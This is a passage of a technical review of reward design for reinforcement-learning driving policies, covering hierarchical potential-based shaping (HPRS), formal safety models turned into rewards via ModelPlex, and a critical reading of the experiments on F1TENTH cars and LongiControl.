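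This ordering holds for single episodes but not for averages. A policy that crashes in 10% of episodes and finishes the other 90% scores at least 1.35 on average, more than any policy that never crashes and never finishes. The ordering also fails if the designer applies the same weights to each requirement separately. Five comfort requirements weighted at 0.25 each add up to 1.25, which exceeds the safety weight of 1.

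Summing rewards over time can also make crashing score higher than driving on, because a crash usually ends the episode. If a car in dense traffic loses 0.5 at every step and has 300 steps left, it will lose 150 by driving on but only 100 by crashing if that is the crash penalty. In its highway-env documentation, the Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards because they may encourage a policy to end an episode early by causing a collision.

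### Requirements and scores in HPRS

Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) tries to build a priority order into a reward that arrives at every step. The same group introduced it in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), and the 2025 article extends the tests from five tasks to eight. The designer writes each requirement with one of four keywords, which also sets its priority:

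| Keyword | Class | When an episode satisfies it | STL counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ensure p | safety | p holds at every step | always p |
| achieve p | goal | p holds at some step | eventually p |
| conquer p | goal | p holds from some step to the end | eventually always p |
| encourage p | comfort | in every case, but more is better | none |

Safety ranks first, then the goal, then comfort. A task has exactly one goal and any number of other requirements. None of the keywords takes a time limit, so the language cannot express a rule such as "restore the gap within 3 seconds of a cut-in".

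Berducci and colleagues use a car on a walled track as their main example. The car must never touch the walls, and its goal is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre line, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently, and change the controls smoothly. These requirements can conflict, since the car can't get round a sharp bend while staying above the minimum speed and within the comfortable steering angle.

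Each requirement rests on a predicate f ≥ 0, where f has a lowest possible value l, a negative number. HPRS derives two scores from it:

b = 1 if f ≥ 0, otherwise 0

c = 1 − min(0, f) / l

The graded score c is 1 whenever the predicate holds. When the predicate is violated, c falls in proportion to the shortfall and reaches 0 at the worst possible value. For the lap, c is the fraction of the track covered so far.

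HPRS scores the goal and comfort with c but safety with b, so the safety score, like a collision penalty, doesn't change until the car hits the wall. Using c for safety would make no difference on this track, because c grades only violations and the episode ends at the first contact. It could make a difference if the predicate turned negative before contact, as the stopping-distance margin does, and the episode continued after a violation. As published, HPRS includes information about near misses only if it has a comfort requirement that provides it, such as one for a comfortable gap.

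### The potential

HPRS multiplies each requirement's score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements, and adds up the results:

Ψ(s) = sum over all requirements φ of [ score of φ × product of the scores of all requirements ranked above φ ]

For one safety requirement with score S, a goal with score L, and comfort scores C₁ to C₅, this becomes

Ψ = S + S·L + S·L·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

The program then adds the change in Ψ to a base reward R, which is 1 if the new state meets the goal and 0 otherwise:

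R′ = R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

This example keeps only two comfort requirements, a speed of at most 3.5 metres per second and a steering angle of at most 0.1 of its maximum. Berducci and colleagues list both limits in the preprint's appendix. If the car can reach at most 4 metres per second, a speed of 3.6 is 0.1 over the limit out of a possible 0.5, so the speed score is 0.8. A steering angle of 0.55 of the maximum is 0.45 over the limit out of a possible 0.9, so the steering score is 0.5.

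| Situation | S | L | Speed | Steering | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in a bend, 40% of the lap done | 1 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.92 |
| past the bend, 45% done, within both limits | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 2.35 |
| in the wall, 45% done | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| in a later bend, 90% done | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.07 |

The shaping rewards add up to 0.43 from the first situation to the second, and to −1.92 from the first situation into the wall. A crash from the later bend brings a penalty of 3.07, so HPRS in effect contains a collision penalty that grows over the lap. The weight of comfort also grows, because L multiplies it, so jerky steering reduces the reward very little just after the start and considerably near the finish.

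The potential ranks safety strictly above progress and comfort, because every safe state on this track scores at least 1 and a state in the wall scores 0. It does not rank progress strictly above comfort. Ψ is 2.5 halfway round the lap with both comfort scores at 1, but only 2.44 at 90% of the lap with both at 0.3. With five comfort requirements, comfort can outweigh progress by much more.

### Why potential-based shaping keeps the best policy

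To see why Ng and colleagues' theorem holds, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁). The potentials of all other intermediate states cancel in the same way, so the shaping rewards change the return by

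γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the ten-metre example, the shaping rewards of −12.08, −6.02 and +2.95 have a discounted sum of −15.15. This equals the discounted last margin minus the first, or 0.99³ × 5 − 20.

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so subtracting it can't change which policy is best. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The cancellation also prevents a car from collecting the same progress reward twice by backing up and driving forward again. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that, in the undiscounted case, shaping leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise says the discounted form removes the risk of reward cycles. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping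 to rewards that lack this form.

The remaining term, γᵀΦ(s_T), has to vanish or be the same for every policy. It goes to zero if episodes never end, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, in the ten-metre example, 4.85 is left over, and a policy could collect more reward by dropping back just before the drive finishes. With a final potential of zero, the last shaping reward is −2 instead of +2.95, and the discounted sum is exactly −20 regardless of the final gap.

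Without discounting, the terminal potential can be any constant, not just zero, as long as it is the same for every ending. With discounting, a nonzero constant would make the sum depend on the length of the episode. The formula must also use the same discount factor as the training algorithm for the intermediate potentials to cancel.

### Where HPRS departs from the conditions

Berducci and colleagues state their guarantee for episodes without discounting, and for γ = 1 the difference Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) has the right form. But they trained every policy with a discount factor of 0.99. The shaping rewards then change the return by

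−Ψ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Ψ(s_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹Ψ(s_T)

The weights on the potentials after s₀ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of those potentials minus the constant Ψ(s₀). The policy therefore earns a lasting reward for being in states with high potential, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

At the start of a lap, gentler steering can be worth more to the learner than the entire base reward. If the lap takes 150 actions, the base reward of 1 for finishing is worth 0.22 at the start. Raising one comfort score by 0.5 throughout that lap adds about 0.26, assuming steady progress.

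The ends of episodes cause a separate problem, even without discounting. The proof subtracts Ψ from the Q-values and shows that the result satisfies the equations of the shaped task, but it doesn't mention final states. On the track, Ψ is 0 after a crash, at least 1 when time runs out and at least 2 after a completed lap. Suppose policy A finishes 90% of its laps and crashes on the others, while policy B finishes 85% and safely runs out of time in the rest. Let Ψ be 5 at the finish and 3 where policy B runs out of time, and leave out the starting potential, which is the same for both.

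| Policy | Base reward alone | With HPRS, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90% finish, 10% crash | 0.90 | 0.9 × (1 + 5) + 0.1 × 0 = 5.40 |
| B: 85% finish, 15% run out of time | 0.85 | 0.85 × (1 + 5) + 0.15 × 3 = 5.55 |

Shaping ranks policy B above policy A, which contradicts the guarantee, but most people would call B the better driver. Policy A scores higher under the base reward because that reward has no comfort term and treats a crash like any other unfinished lap. If the guarantee held exactly, A would also rank higher under HPRS, so the final policy's priority on safety comes from HPRS's departures from the theorem.

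A designer who wants the guarantee can use γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) as the shaping term, with a final potential of zero, and put collisions and comfort in the base reward, so that shaping serves only to speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this separation highly attractive in theory but notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct rewards.

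### Driving and car following

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on two simulated driving tasks. A car had to complete a lap of a walled track, first alone and then behind another car without hitting it. A simple controller drove the lead car at 1.25 to 1.75 metres per second. The policy received distance readings from a laser scanner, an estimate of the car's speed and its own recent actions, and set a target speed and a steering angle.

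For each reward, Berducci and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic using 10 random seeds, each for one million steps, with a limit of 300 actions per episode. They tested each policy on 50 episodes, for a total of 500 test episodes per reward. Experts had defined the hand-designed reward for each environment. TLTL gives the robustness of all the requirements together at the end of the episode, and the sliding-window reward is Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's. One weighted sum gave every requirement a weight of 1, and the other gave safety a weight of 1, the goal 0.5 and each comfort requirement 0.25.

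| Reward | Lap: safe | Lap: safe and finished | Following: safe | Following: safe and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand-designed | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TLTL | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| sliding window | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| weighted sum, equal | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| weighted sum, decreasing | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| HPRS | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The figures are shares of test episodes and are the same in the 2021 preprint. On the lap task, HPRS was much safer than the hand-designed reward, but its policies finished no more often. With the hand-designed reward, the car crashed in 26% of episodes and finished all the others. With HPRS, it crashed in 3% and failed to finish in another 24%. This is an improvement by the stated priorities, which rank safety first.

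The priority order had no visible benefit on this task, since the decreasing weighted sum did about as well on both measures. In car following, HPRS did much better than the weighted sums, finishing safely in 99% of episodes compared with 81% for the better of them, but the hand-designed reward reached 97%. Berducci and colleagues don't report how much these percentages vary between seeds, and 50 episodes from the same policy are not independent trials, so differences of two or three points mean little.

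Policies trained with TLTL came closest to the parked car. In car following, they stayed safe in 94% of episodes but finished only 12%. Berducci and colleagues attribute such results to dominance, which can persist even after normalisation. The delayed reward is another likely cause, since soft actor-critic has to estimate the value of each step and Li and colleagues' algorithm does not. In *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Liu and Belta (2022) faced the same delay with teams of robots in a grid world and added two further rewards at every step.

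More surprisingly, the car hit the wall in all 500 lap episodes with the sliding-window reward. This reward used the sum-and-product definition, under which the negative scores of two violated requirements can multiply to a positive one. It may therefore have rewarded violations, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Berducci and colleagues programmed the competing rewards themselves and acknowledge that full reproducibility is difficult without a common framework. They released their code as a library called auto-shaping. They tuned soft actor-critic on the original, hand-designed rewards, which if anything favours those rewards in the comparison. But they tried only two sets of weights for the weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully tuned sum would do.

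The six other tasks provide better evidence against fixed weights. These are the shares of episodes that were safe and reached the goal:

| Task | Hand-designed | Weighted, equal | Weighted, decreasing | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cart-pole with an obstacle | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| lunar lander with an obstacle | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| two-legged walker | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
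| the same walker on rough ground | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| four-legged Ant | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

Both weighted sums did well on the first two tasks and failed on rough ground and with Humanoid. On Ant, halving the weights from class to class reduced success from 73% to 7%. HPRS never collapsed in this way, although nobody adjusted it for each task. (Berducci and colleagues trained Ant and Humanoid with PPO instead of soft actor-critic.)

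They also report that HPRS came within 5% of the best reward on all eight tasks, based on a combined measure that multiplies success by the share of time for which the comfort requirements held. On Humanoid, HPRS scored 0.28 on this measure and the hand-designed reward scored 0.23, although HPRS reached the goal in 74% of episodes and the hand-designed reward in 99%. Greater comfort thus made up for missed goals in the combined measure, contrary to the stated priorities.

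### What the comfort requirements changed

To measure the effect of the comfort requirements, which rank lowest, Berducci and colleagues trained a second set of HPRS policies without them. The table shows the share of time each comfort requirement was met.

| Task and requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Lap: near the centre line | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Lap: at least the minimum speed | 0.48 | 0.89 |
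| Lap: at most the maximum speed | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Lap: gentle steering | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lap: smooth control | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Following: minimum distance | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Following: maximum distance | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Following: gentle steering | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Following: smooth control | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Control became much smoother in both tasks, and the car slowed down on the lap. The share of time it spent within both speed limits rose from 25% to 47%, but it now spent 52% of the time below the minimum of 2 metres per second. (Any speed meets at least one of the limits, so the share within both is the sum of the two individual shares minus 1.) The slower driving could explain some of the unfinished laps. The longer of the two training tracks measures 51.65 metres, and the car has 30 seconds to finish it (300 actions at ten per second), so it has to average 1.7 metres per second. Berducci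 and colleagues don't report how often the policies trained without comfort finished.

In car following, the same calculation shows no improvement in distance keeping. The car was within the comfortable range 45% of the time with the comfort requirements and 46% without them. Adding the requirements changed which side of the range the car missed on, but the direction of the change is unclear. The requirements use positive distances, which would mean that the car trained with them followed too closely more often. But the preprint's appendix lists the minimum as −2 metres and the maximum as −1.5, as if distance behind the leader were negative, which would mean that the car was too far behind more often.

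These changes are also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. With a discount of 0.99, the base reward has a discounted value at the start of 0.37 if the lap takes 100 actions and 0.14 if it takes 200, so the best policy for the base reward drives as fast as it safely can. The policies trained without comfort requirements exceeded the maximum speed 64% of the time, and adding those requirements reduced this to 1%. Incomplete training might explain part of the difference, but directly rewarding comfort would produce exactly this change.

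### Transfer to model cars

Berducci and colleagues then ran HPRS policies on one-tenth-scale F1TENTH racing cars. During training they varied the sensor noise, the steering and speed response and the car's top speed, so that the policies would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real car. They trained the lap policy on two tracks and ran it on a physical copy of the shorter one, which is 21.25 metres long and has tight bends. They trained and ran the car-following policy on a 13.5-metre circuit. An onboard computer chose a new action ten times per second using the laser scans, the estimated speed and the most recent actions.

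The lap policy completed a full lap, and a video shows the other car following its leader at a comfortable distance. Berducci and colleagues conclude that ranking the requirements makes transfer easier. Smoother control plausibly helps a real motor and steering servo, but they don't report how many attempts or crashes there were on the physical cars, and they didn't run a policy trained with another reward for comparison.

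## A complete example: a reward from a verified braking model

*Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) starts from a model of the car and its controller, for which a proof can show that every permitted choice is safe. A theorem prover converts the permitted choices into a formula, and the robustness of that formula becomes part of the reward. By contrast, the stopping-distance margin for car following uses a formula that the designer derives by hand, and the safety score in HPRS doesn't change until the car touches the wall. Qian and Mitsch's test case is small, a single car on a road with changing speed limits, but it covers every step from the model to trained agents.

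### The model

A *hybrid program* describes a system in which a controller acts at intervals and physics runs continuously in between. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank. The controller chooses any flow between −1 litre per second, which drains the tank, and (m − x)/ε, where m is the capacity, x is the present level and ε is the longest time until the next choice. The level then changes at that rate for at most ε seconds, and the two steps repeat any number of times. The program deliberately leaves the choice of flow open, so a proof about it covers every controller that stays within the permitted range, whether it is a neural network or a hand-written rule.

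Qian and Mitsch's program for the car repeats three steps:

1. If the speed v is at or below the desired speed, the controller chooses any acceleration between −B and A. If v is at or above the desired speed, it chooses between −B and 0.
2. If the distance to the next speed limit is S or less, full braking at rate B replaces the choice.
3. The car moves with that acceleration for at most ε seconds, without rolling backwards.

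If d is the next speed limit, the distance S is

S = (v² − d²) / (2B) + (A/B + 1) × (½ A ε² + v ε)

The first part of S is the distance the car covers while braking from v to d. The second part is a reserve for one control cycle, because the controller can't act again for up to ε seconds and the car might accelerate at the full rate A in that time. It would then travel vε + ½Aε² and need a further A/B times that distance to lose the extra speed. S is the RSS distance when both vehicles brake at the same rate, the reaction time is ε, and the new limit replaces the lead car's speed.

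In the experiment, A and B are both 3 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds. A car at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) that approaches a 40 km/h limit (11.1 m/s) needs 61.7 metres to brake and 4.5 metres in reserve, so it has to start braking 66.2 metres before the limit begins.

### The safety proof

The property to prove is that the car never enters the new zone faster than d. The proof has to cover every sequence of choices that the program permits, whereas a simulation checks only one. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every repetition of the program, and implies the property.

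A suitable invariant is that the remaining distance is at least (v² − d²)/(2B), which is enough for full braking to slow the car to d in time. Suppose this holds at the start of a cycle. If the remaining distance is more than S, a full cycle of maximum acceleration still leaves enough room to brake, because S includes the reserve. If the distance is S or less, the car brakes at B, which reduces the distance it needs by exactly the distance it covers. The invariant therefore holds in both cases. When the remaining distance reaches zero, the invariant implies that v is at most d.

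Qian and Mitsch adapted their program from the train protection model in Platzer and Quesel's *European Train Control System* (2009). Platzer and Quesel used the theorem prover KeYmaera to verify that the train protocol is safe, and proved that it remains correct when the train's motion is disturbed. Qian and Mitsch don't give a separate proof for the adapted version.

The proof reduces "always enter a zone at or below its limit", a rule about a whole drive, to a condition on each choice of acceleration. The reward therefore needs no sliding window, stored history or automaton. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, contrasts this with Signal Temporal Logic, in which the engineer has to write such predictive conditions by hand.

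The proof holds only for a car that behaves like the model. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 2 m/s², slowing from 80 to 40 km/h would take 93 metres, and a car that began braking 66 metres before the zone would enter it too fast.

### How ModelPlex produces a formula

A program with open choices, loops and differential equations is too slow to evaluate at every training step. ModelPlex, the method of Mitsch and Platzer, does the difficult part in advance. A theorem prover takes the question of whether any run of the hybrid program leads from one given state to another, and removes the program's constructs one at a time until only arithmetic remains. An open choice becomes a statement that some value exists, and the prover substitutes the observed value for it. A restriction on the choice becomes an inequality.

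For the controller of the water tank, the result is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

where x comes from the state before the choice and f⁺, the chosen flow, from the state just after it. Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, now contains 9.8, and the next choice is half a second away. The largest permitted flow is 0.4 litres per second. A controller that chooses 1 violates the formula immediately, whereas a direct check of the water level would find nothing wrong until the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer reject the direct check for this reason.

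ModelPlex can also produce formulas that compare the physical system with the model, which would detect weak brakes. Qian and Mitsch use only the controller's part, so their reward can score the agent's chosen action before the simulator moves the car.

### Scoring a car that brakes too late

Applying ModelPlex to the speed model gives a formula with three branches joined by "or". The scoring rules come from Signal Temporal Logic. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the 40 km/h zone and driving at exactly the current limit of 80 km/h, and the agent chooses zero acceleration.

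| Branch | Requirements | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| normal driving | speed from 0 to the desired speed, acceleration from −B to A, distance more than S | −6.2, from distance |
| above the desired speed | speed at or above the desired speed, acceleration from −B to 0, distance more than S | −6.2, from distance |
| emergency braking | acceleration exactly −B, distance S or less | −3, from acceleration |

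The score is the largest of these values, −3, which comes from the difference between the chosen acceleration of 0 and the required −3 m/s². The missing 6.2 metres do not set the score because 3 is less than 6.2, even though the first number is in metres per second squared and the second is in metres. This is the mixing of units described earlier.

The same calculation for other distances and actions shows how the score behaves.

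| Distance left | No acceleration | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² | Speed on entering the zone after constant full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | −1.2 | −1 | +1.2 | 37 km/h |
| 60 m | −3 | −1 | +6.2 | 42 km/h |
| 30 m | −3 | −1 | +22.2 | 64 km/h |

A car that keeps its speed gets −3 at both 60 metres and 30 metres, so the size of the penalty doesn't reflect how late the car is to brake and can't serve as a measure of danger. It may still be a reasonable reward, because the agent can change only its acceleration at that moment, and the score improves steadily as it brakes harder. A car that waits longer also collects the penalty at more steps.

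The positive scores are more misleading, because under full braking they rise as the car gets closer. The margin for "distance S or less" measures how clearly the emergency branch applies. At 30 metres the formula holds with a score of +22.2, although the car will enter the zone 24 km/h too fast. This is consistent with the proof, because Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee for a controller's choice assumes that the invariant was true beforehand, and at 80 km/h the invariant is false at any distance below 61.7 metres.

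An action with a negative score can also be safe. Mitsch describes a negative margin as meaning that the action will inevitably lead to a violation unless a safe fallback replaces it. But at 65 metres, a car that keeps its speed for one cycle has 62.8 metres left and needs 61.7 to slow down in time, which it can do if it brakes at the next step. The formula gives a score of −1.2 because S always reserves room for full acceleration, whatever action the agent has chosen.

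The formula also constrains only the choice of acceleration, not the speed itself. A car doing 80 km/h in the middle of the 40 zone, 100 metres before a limit of 50, satisfies the branch for cars above the desired speed with a score of exactly 0, as long as it doesn't accelerate. It violates the formula only when it comes within 55 metres of the next limit without braking fully. The model is consistent, since a car that obeyed it would never have entered the zone so fast, but a learning agent will get into such states.

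### Equalities

Emergency braking requires the acceleration a to be exactly −B. The ordinary definition treats this equality as two inequalities, a + B ≥ 0 and −(a + B) ≥ 0, and takes the smaller margin, −|a + B|, which can never exceed zero. When the car brakes correctly, this margin is zero, so the minimum across the emergency branch would not reflect the size of any positive margins there.

Qian and Mitsch use two cases to score an "and" that contains an equality. If the equality holds, they leave it out and score the remaining conditions. If it fails, they ignore the remaining conditions and the score is minus the size of the error. Full braking at 60 metres therefore gets +6.2 in the table instead of 0. Qian and Mitsch prove that the sign still shows whether the formula holds, except that a score of exactly zero is again inconclusive.

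The drawback is that the reward jumps at 3 m/s². At 60 metres, braking at 2.99 m/s² scores −0.01 and braking at 3 m/s² scores +6.2. A policy that draws its actions from a continuous range will seldom hit exactly 3 m/s² unless the program clips its output there, so almost perfect emergency braking usually counts as a violation. A designer could avoid this by requiring braking of at least 2.9 m/s² and proving the model safe for that rate.

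### Adding the score only on violation

The first reward that Qian and Mitsch build from the score, which they call the *logical constraint reward*, is

R = G, if the formula holds

R = G + score, if it fails

where G is the reward for everything except safety. They leave out positive scores so that the agent doesn't become overcautious. This is the cap at zero again, and here it also discards the misleading +22.2.

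The reward for everything else, G, can still outweigh a violation if its values are larger. Qian and Mitsch therefore suggest subtracting a constant from the reward for every violation, equal in size to the most negative value G can take. In the experiment the constant is 1, so the car at 60 metres with zero acceleration gets −3 − 1 = −4 in addition to G.

The environment in that experiment comes from *LongiControl*, by Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues, and its formulas make the choice of 1 doubtful. One term of G is the change in acceleration divided by the step length of 0.1 seconds, with a weight of 1. Going from zero to full braking in a single step therefore incurs a penalty of 3/0.1 = 30 by the published definition. A constant of 1 is far too small to exceed that, so the agent has a strong incentive to delay or soften an emergency stop.

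### Rescaling

Qian and Mitsch also rescale the score to set priorities. A rescaling function may change the size of a score but must keep its sign and map zero to zero, so rescaling doesn't change whether the formula counts as satisfied.

Their "strong penalty" leaves positive scores alone and cubes negative ones. A score of −2 becomes −8, as intended, but −0.5 becomes −0.125, so the function reduces the penalty for every violation smaller than 1. Which violations these are depends on the unit. A violation of 0.5 metres per second is 1.8 kilometres per hour, and the cube of −1.8 is −5.8. Multiplying negative scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase the penalty for every violation. So would subtracting 1 before cubing, because the number being cubed would then always be below −1.

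Two other functions change the reward for positive scores. "Boundary preference" replaces a positive score x with 1/x to encourage driving just below a limit. It has no upper bound, so a margin of 0.001 earns 1,000, but exceeding the limit even slightly brings a penalty. "Distance preference" uses e^(−(x − 1.5)²), which peaks at 1 when the margin is 1.5. It suits an instruction such as "stay a little below the limit". By design, both functions reverse part of the robustness ranking, since a wider margin can now earn less.

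Rescaling can also apply to individual predicates inside the formula. For the predicate "speed at most the desired speed", Qian and Mitsch use the cube root for violations smaller than 1 and the cube for larger ones. An excess of 0.5 then scores −0.79 and an excess of 2 scores −8, which fixes the flaw in the strong penalty. For the opposite predicate, "speed at least the desired speed", they swap the two powers, because slow driving should be penalized only lightly. However, in the line that applies the two functions to the formula, the paper swaps their arguments. If the code did the same, the penalty would be light for speeding and heavy for slow driving.

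Because the formula takes a maximum over its branches, a stronger penalty in one branch may have no effect. Suppose the car is 2 m/s above the desired speed, accelerates at 1 m/s², and is far from the next limit. Rescaling changes the score of the normal branch from −2 to −8. But the branch for cars above the desired speed scores −1 because the car is accelerating when it shouldn't, so the whole formula scores −1 both before and after rescaling.

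### The potential-based variant

Another of Qian and Mitsch's rewards adds the change in the score from one step to the next:

R′ = R + score of the present choice − score of the previous choice

This is potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1. The potential depends on an action as well as a state, which the theorem doesn't allow in general. This dependence causes little trouble here because the car's state includes its last acceleration, so it nearly determines the previous score.

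Qian and Mitsch trained with the settings that Dohmen and colleagues published, which include a discount factor of 0.99. This creates the same mismatch as in HPRS, where it left a lasting reward for states with high potential. The effect is modest in ordinary cruising. A score that is higher by 1 at every later step raises the discounted return by about 1, while driving 1 m/s below an 80 km/h limit lowers it by about 4.5 over a long drive. Late braking is more of a concern, because this variant uses the positive scores. If a car keeps its speed until 30 metres and then brakes fully, its score rises from −3 to +22.2 and it receives a reward of 25.2 in one step. It loses this reward when the score falls again, but the discount makes the loss slightly smaller than the gain.

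Even with a correct discount, the reward may not discourage speeding. Qian and Mitsch write that the new safety rewards replace the environment's speeding penalty. If that includes the potential-based variant, the reward R has no speeding term, and correct shaping would leave R's best policy unchanged. Dohmen and colleagues trained an agent without such a term, only to minimise the difference between its speed and the limit, and it broke the limits because driving 5 km/h too fast was penalised as much as driving 5 km/h too slow.

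### The LongiControl experiment

LongiControl simulates an electric car in a single lane. The agent sets the acceleration ten times per second and receives the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the next two limits if they are within 150 metres. The 66 metres needed for braking are well within that range. Other road users could appear only as additional speed limits, so no collision can occur.

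The environment's own reward, which served as the baseline, has four penalties:

| Penalty | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the limit | difference between speed and limit, divided by the limit | 1 |
| energy | estimated consumption | 0.5 |
| jerk | change in acceleration, divided by 0.1 s | 1 |
| speeding | 1 if above the limit, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The baseline's speeding penalty is the same for 1 km/h over the limit as for 40 km/h over, and it starts only once the car is speeding. At 60 metres from the 40 km/h zone, a car doing 80 km/h gets no safety penalty from the baseline but gets −4 from the logical constraint reward. If the car holds 80 km/h inside the zone, it gets a penalty of 1 at each step from the baseline but usually none from the logical constraint reward.

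The limits were 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 up to 500, 40 up to 750, and 50 after that. Qian and Mitsch used the formula in two configurations. In configuration 1, the car must be at or below the next limit when the next zone begins, which is the legal requirement. In configuration 2, it only has to be at or below the current limit by the end of the zone. Qian and Mitsch chose this unusual rule to test whether changing the model would change the agent's behaviour. They trained one reward variant in configuration 1 and three in configuration 2, all with soft actor-critic. Episodes continued after a violation, so an agent couldn't avoid further penalties by ending the drive.

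Dohmen and colleagues describe a car whose strongest braking depends on its speed, whereas Qian and Mitsch give a fixed acceleration range of −3 to 3 m/s². At any speed where the simulated car can't brake at exactly 3 m/s², it can't satisfy the emergency branch.

| Reward | Configuration | Learning rate | Epochs until convergence | Training return | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
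| baseline | none | 0.0001 | 3,000 | −200 | none mentioned |
| logical constraint | 1 | 0.00001 | 1,250 | −300 | some agents, before a lower limit |
| logical constraint | 2 | 0.00001 | 1,750 | −325 | none by the formula |
| with rescaled speed terms | 2 | 0.00001 | 3,000 | −310 | on entering the 40 zone |
| potential-based | 2 | 0.00001 | 2,250 | −300 | none by the formula |

Three of the four variants levelled off earlier than the baseline, and the rescaled one took just as long. Qian and Mitsch count this as faster training. However, the table reports each agent's return in its own reward, so the values can't be compared, and the paper gives no criterion for convergence. The tenfold difference in learning rate also confounds the comparison. A smaller rate usually slows learning, which would make the early convergence more impressive, but it can also make a curve look flat while the policy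 is still improving.

The baseline agent had the highest return on the baseline's reward, as expected, since it was the only agent trained on it. The other agents drove further below the limit. Qian and Mitsch interpret both results as signs of more robust driving. Dohmen and colleagues' account of ordinary training suggests that the other agents may instead have learned less. In that account, the agent first stood still, then drove but ignored the limits, then obeyed them but drove rather slowly, and drove close to them only after still longer training. An agent that has learned less would therefore also stay further below the limit. Because the learning rates differed, the experiment can't show whether the agents were more cautious or just less fully trained.

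The paper gives even less evidence on violations. Qian and Mitsch say they evaluated the number and size of speed-limit violations, but they report no counts. The final plots average five evaluation runs. In configuration 1, some agents obeyed the limits and others broke them when the next limit was lower than the current one, which is when the braking-distance condition matters. The paper doesn't give the share of agents that failed.

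In configuration 2, a car can satisfy the formula while driving well above the posted limit. A car doing 80 km/h in the 80 zone has to brake only in the last 4.5 metres. It can then enter the 40 zone at about 78 km/h and hold that speed until 62 metres before the zone ends. The agent with rescaled speed terms behaved much as this configuration encourages, reaching 80 km/h near the end of the 80 zone, but it violated even this formula as it entered the 40 zone. Its behaviour shows that the formal model can influence what an agent learns. However, only the single variant in configuration 1 is relevant to keeping to a speed limit, and its agents were not reliably safe.

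Qian and Mitsch suggest stronger rescaling for those agents and an action filter for the remaining violations. Mitsch's later framework combines these measures. The reward trains the agent to stay within the model, so that a monitor seldom has to override it. A separate tool checks the trained network against the same formula for all inputs, and the monitor stays in place where that check fails. Mitsch only sketches this framework and reports no experiment.

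## Results in driving and collision avoidance

The car in LongiControl drives alone, so that experiment could not measure collisions. Most of the other driving studies include at least one other vehicle, but they use robustness in different ways. In some, a critic learns from robustness as the reward. In others, a planner maximises it, or a test program minimises it to find dangerous situations. A low collision rate is therefore evidence for a robustness reward only in studies where the policy learned from one.

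### A critic inside a motion planner

Huang and colleagues keep the critic of an actor-critic algorithm but replace the actor with a conventional motion planner. Every half second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds, discards those that the car couldn't follow or that would cause a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost from the rest. The cost includes the negative of the critic's values for the states along the trajectory, so higher expected rewards lower the cost. The critic learns from the resulting drives.

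The critic is meant to account for events more than two seconds away. Suppose a car is overtaking a long lorry, and a no-overtaking zone begins further ahead. Every candidate trajectory may obey the rule for the next two seconds, so a planner that scores only those two seconds continues to overtake. By the time the zone is two seconds away, the car may have no room to return to the right lane. A critic trained on such episodes can assign the left lane a low value earlier.

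Huang and colleagues chose three interstate rules. Two come from Maierhofer and colleagues: the safe-distance rule R_G1 and a simplified version of R_I2, which forbids driving faster than the traffic to the left unless that traffic is congested or queueing. The third, R_I6, is new and requires the car to be in the rightmost lane wherever a no-overtaking sign applies. The highD recordings contain no such signs, so the researchers inserted one into each of their 100 scenarios, at a random point between 100 and 350 metres along the road. They trained a separate critic for each rule for 20,000 steps.

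### The added progress reward

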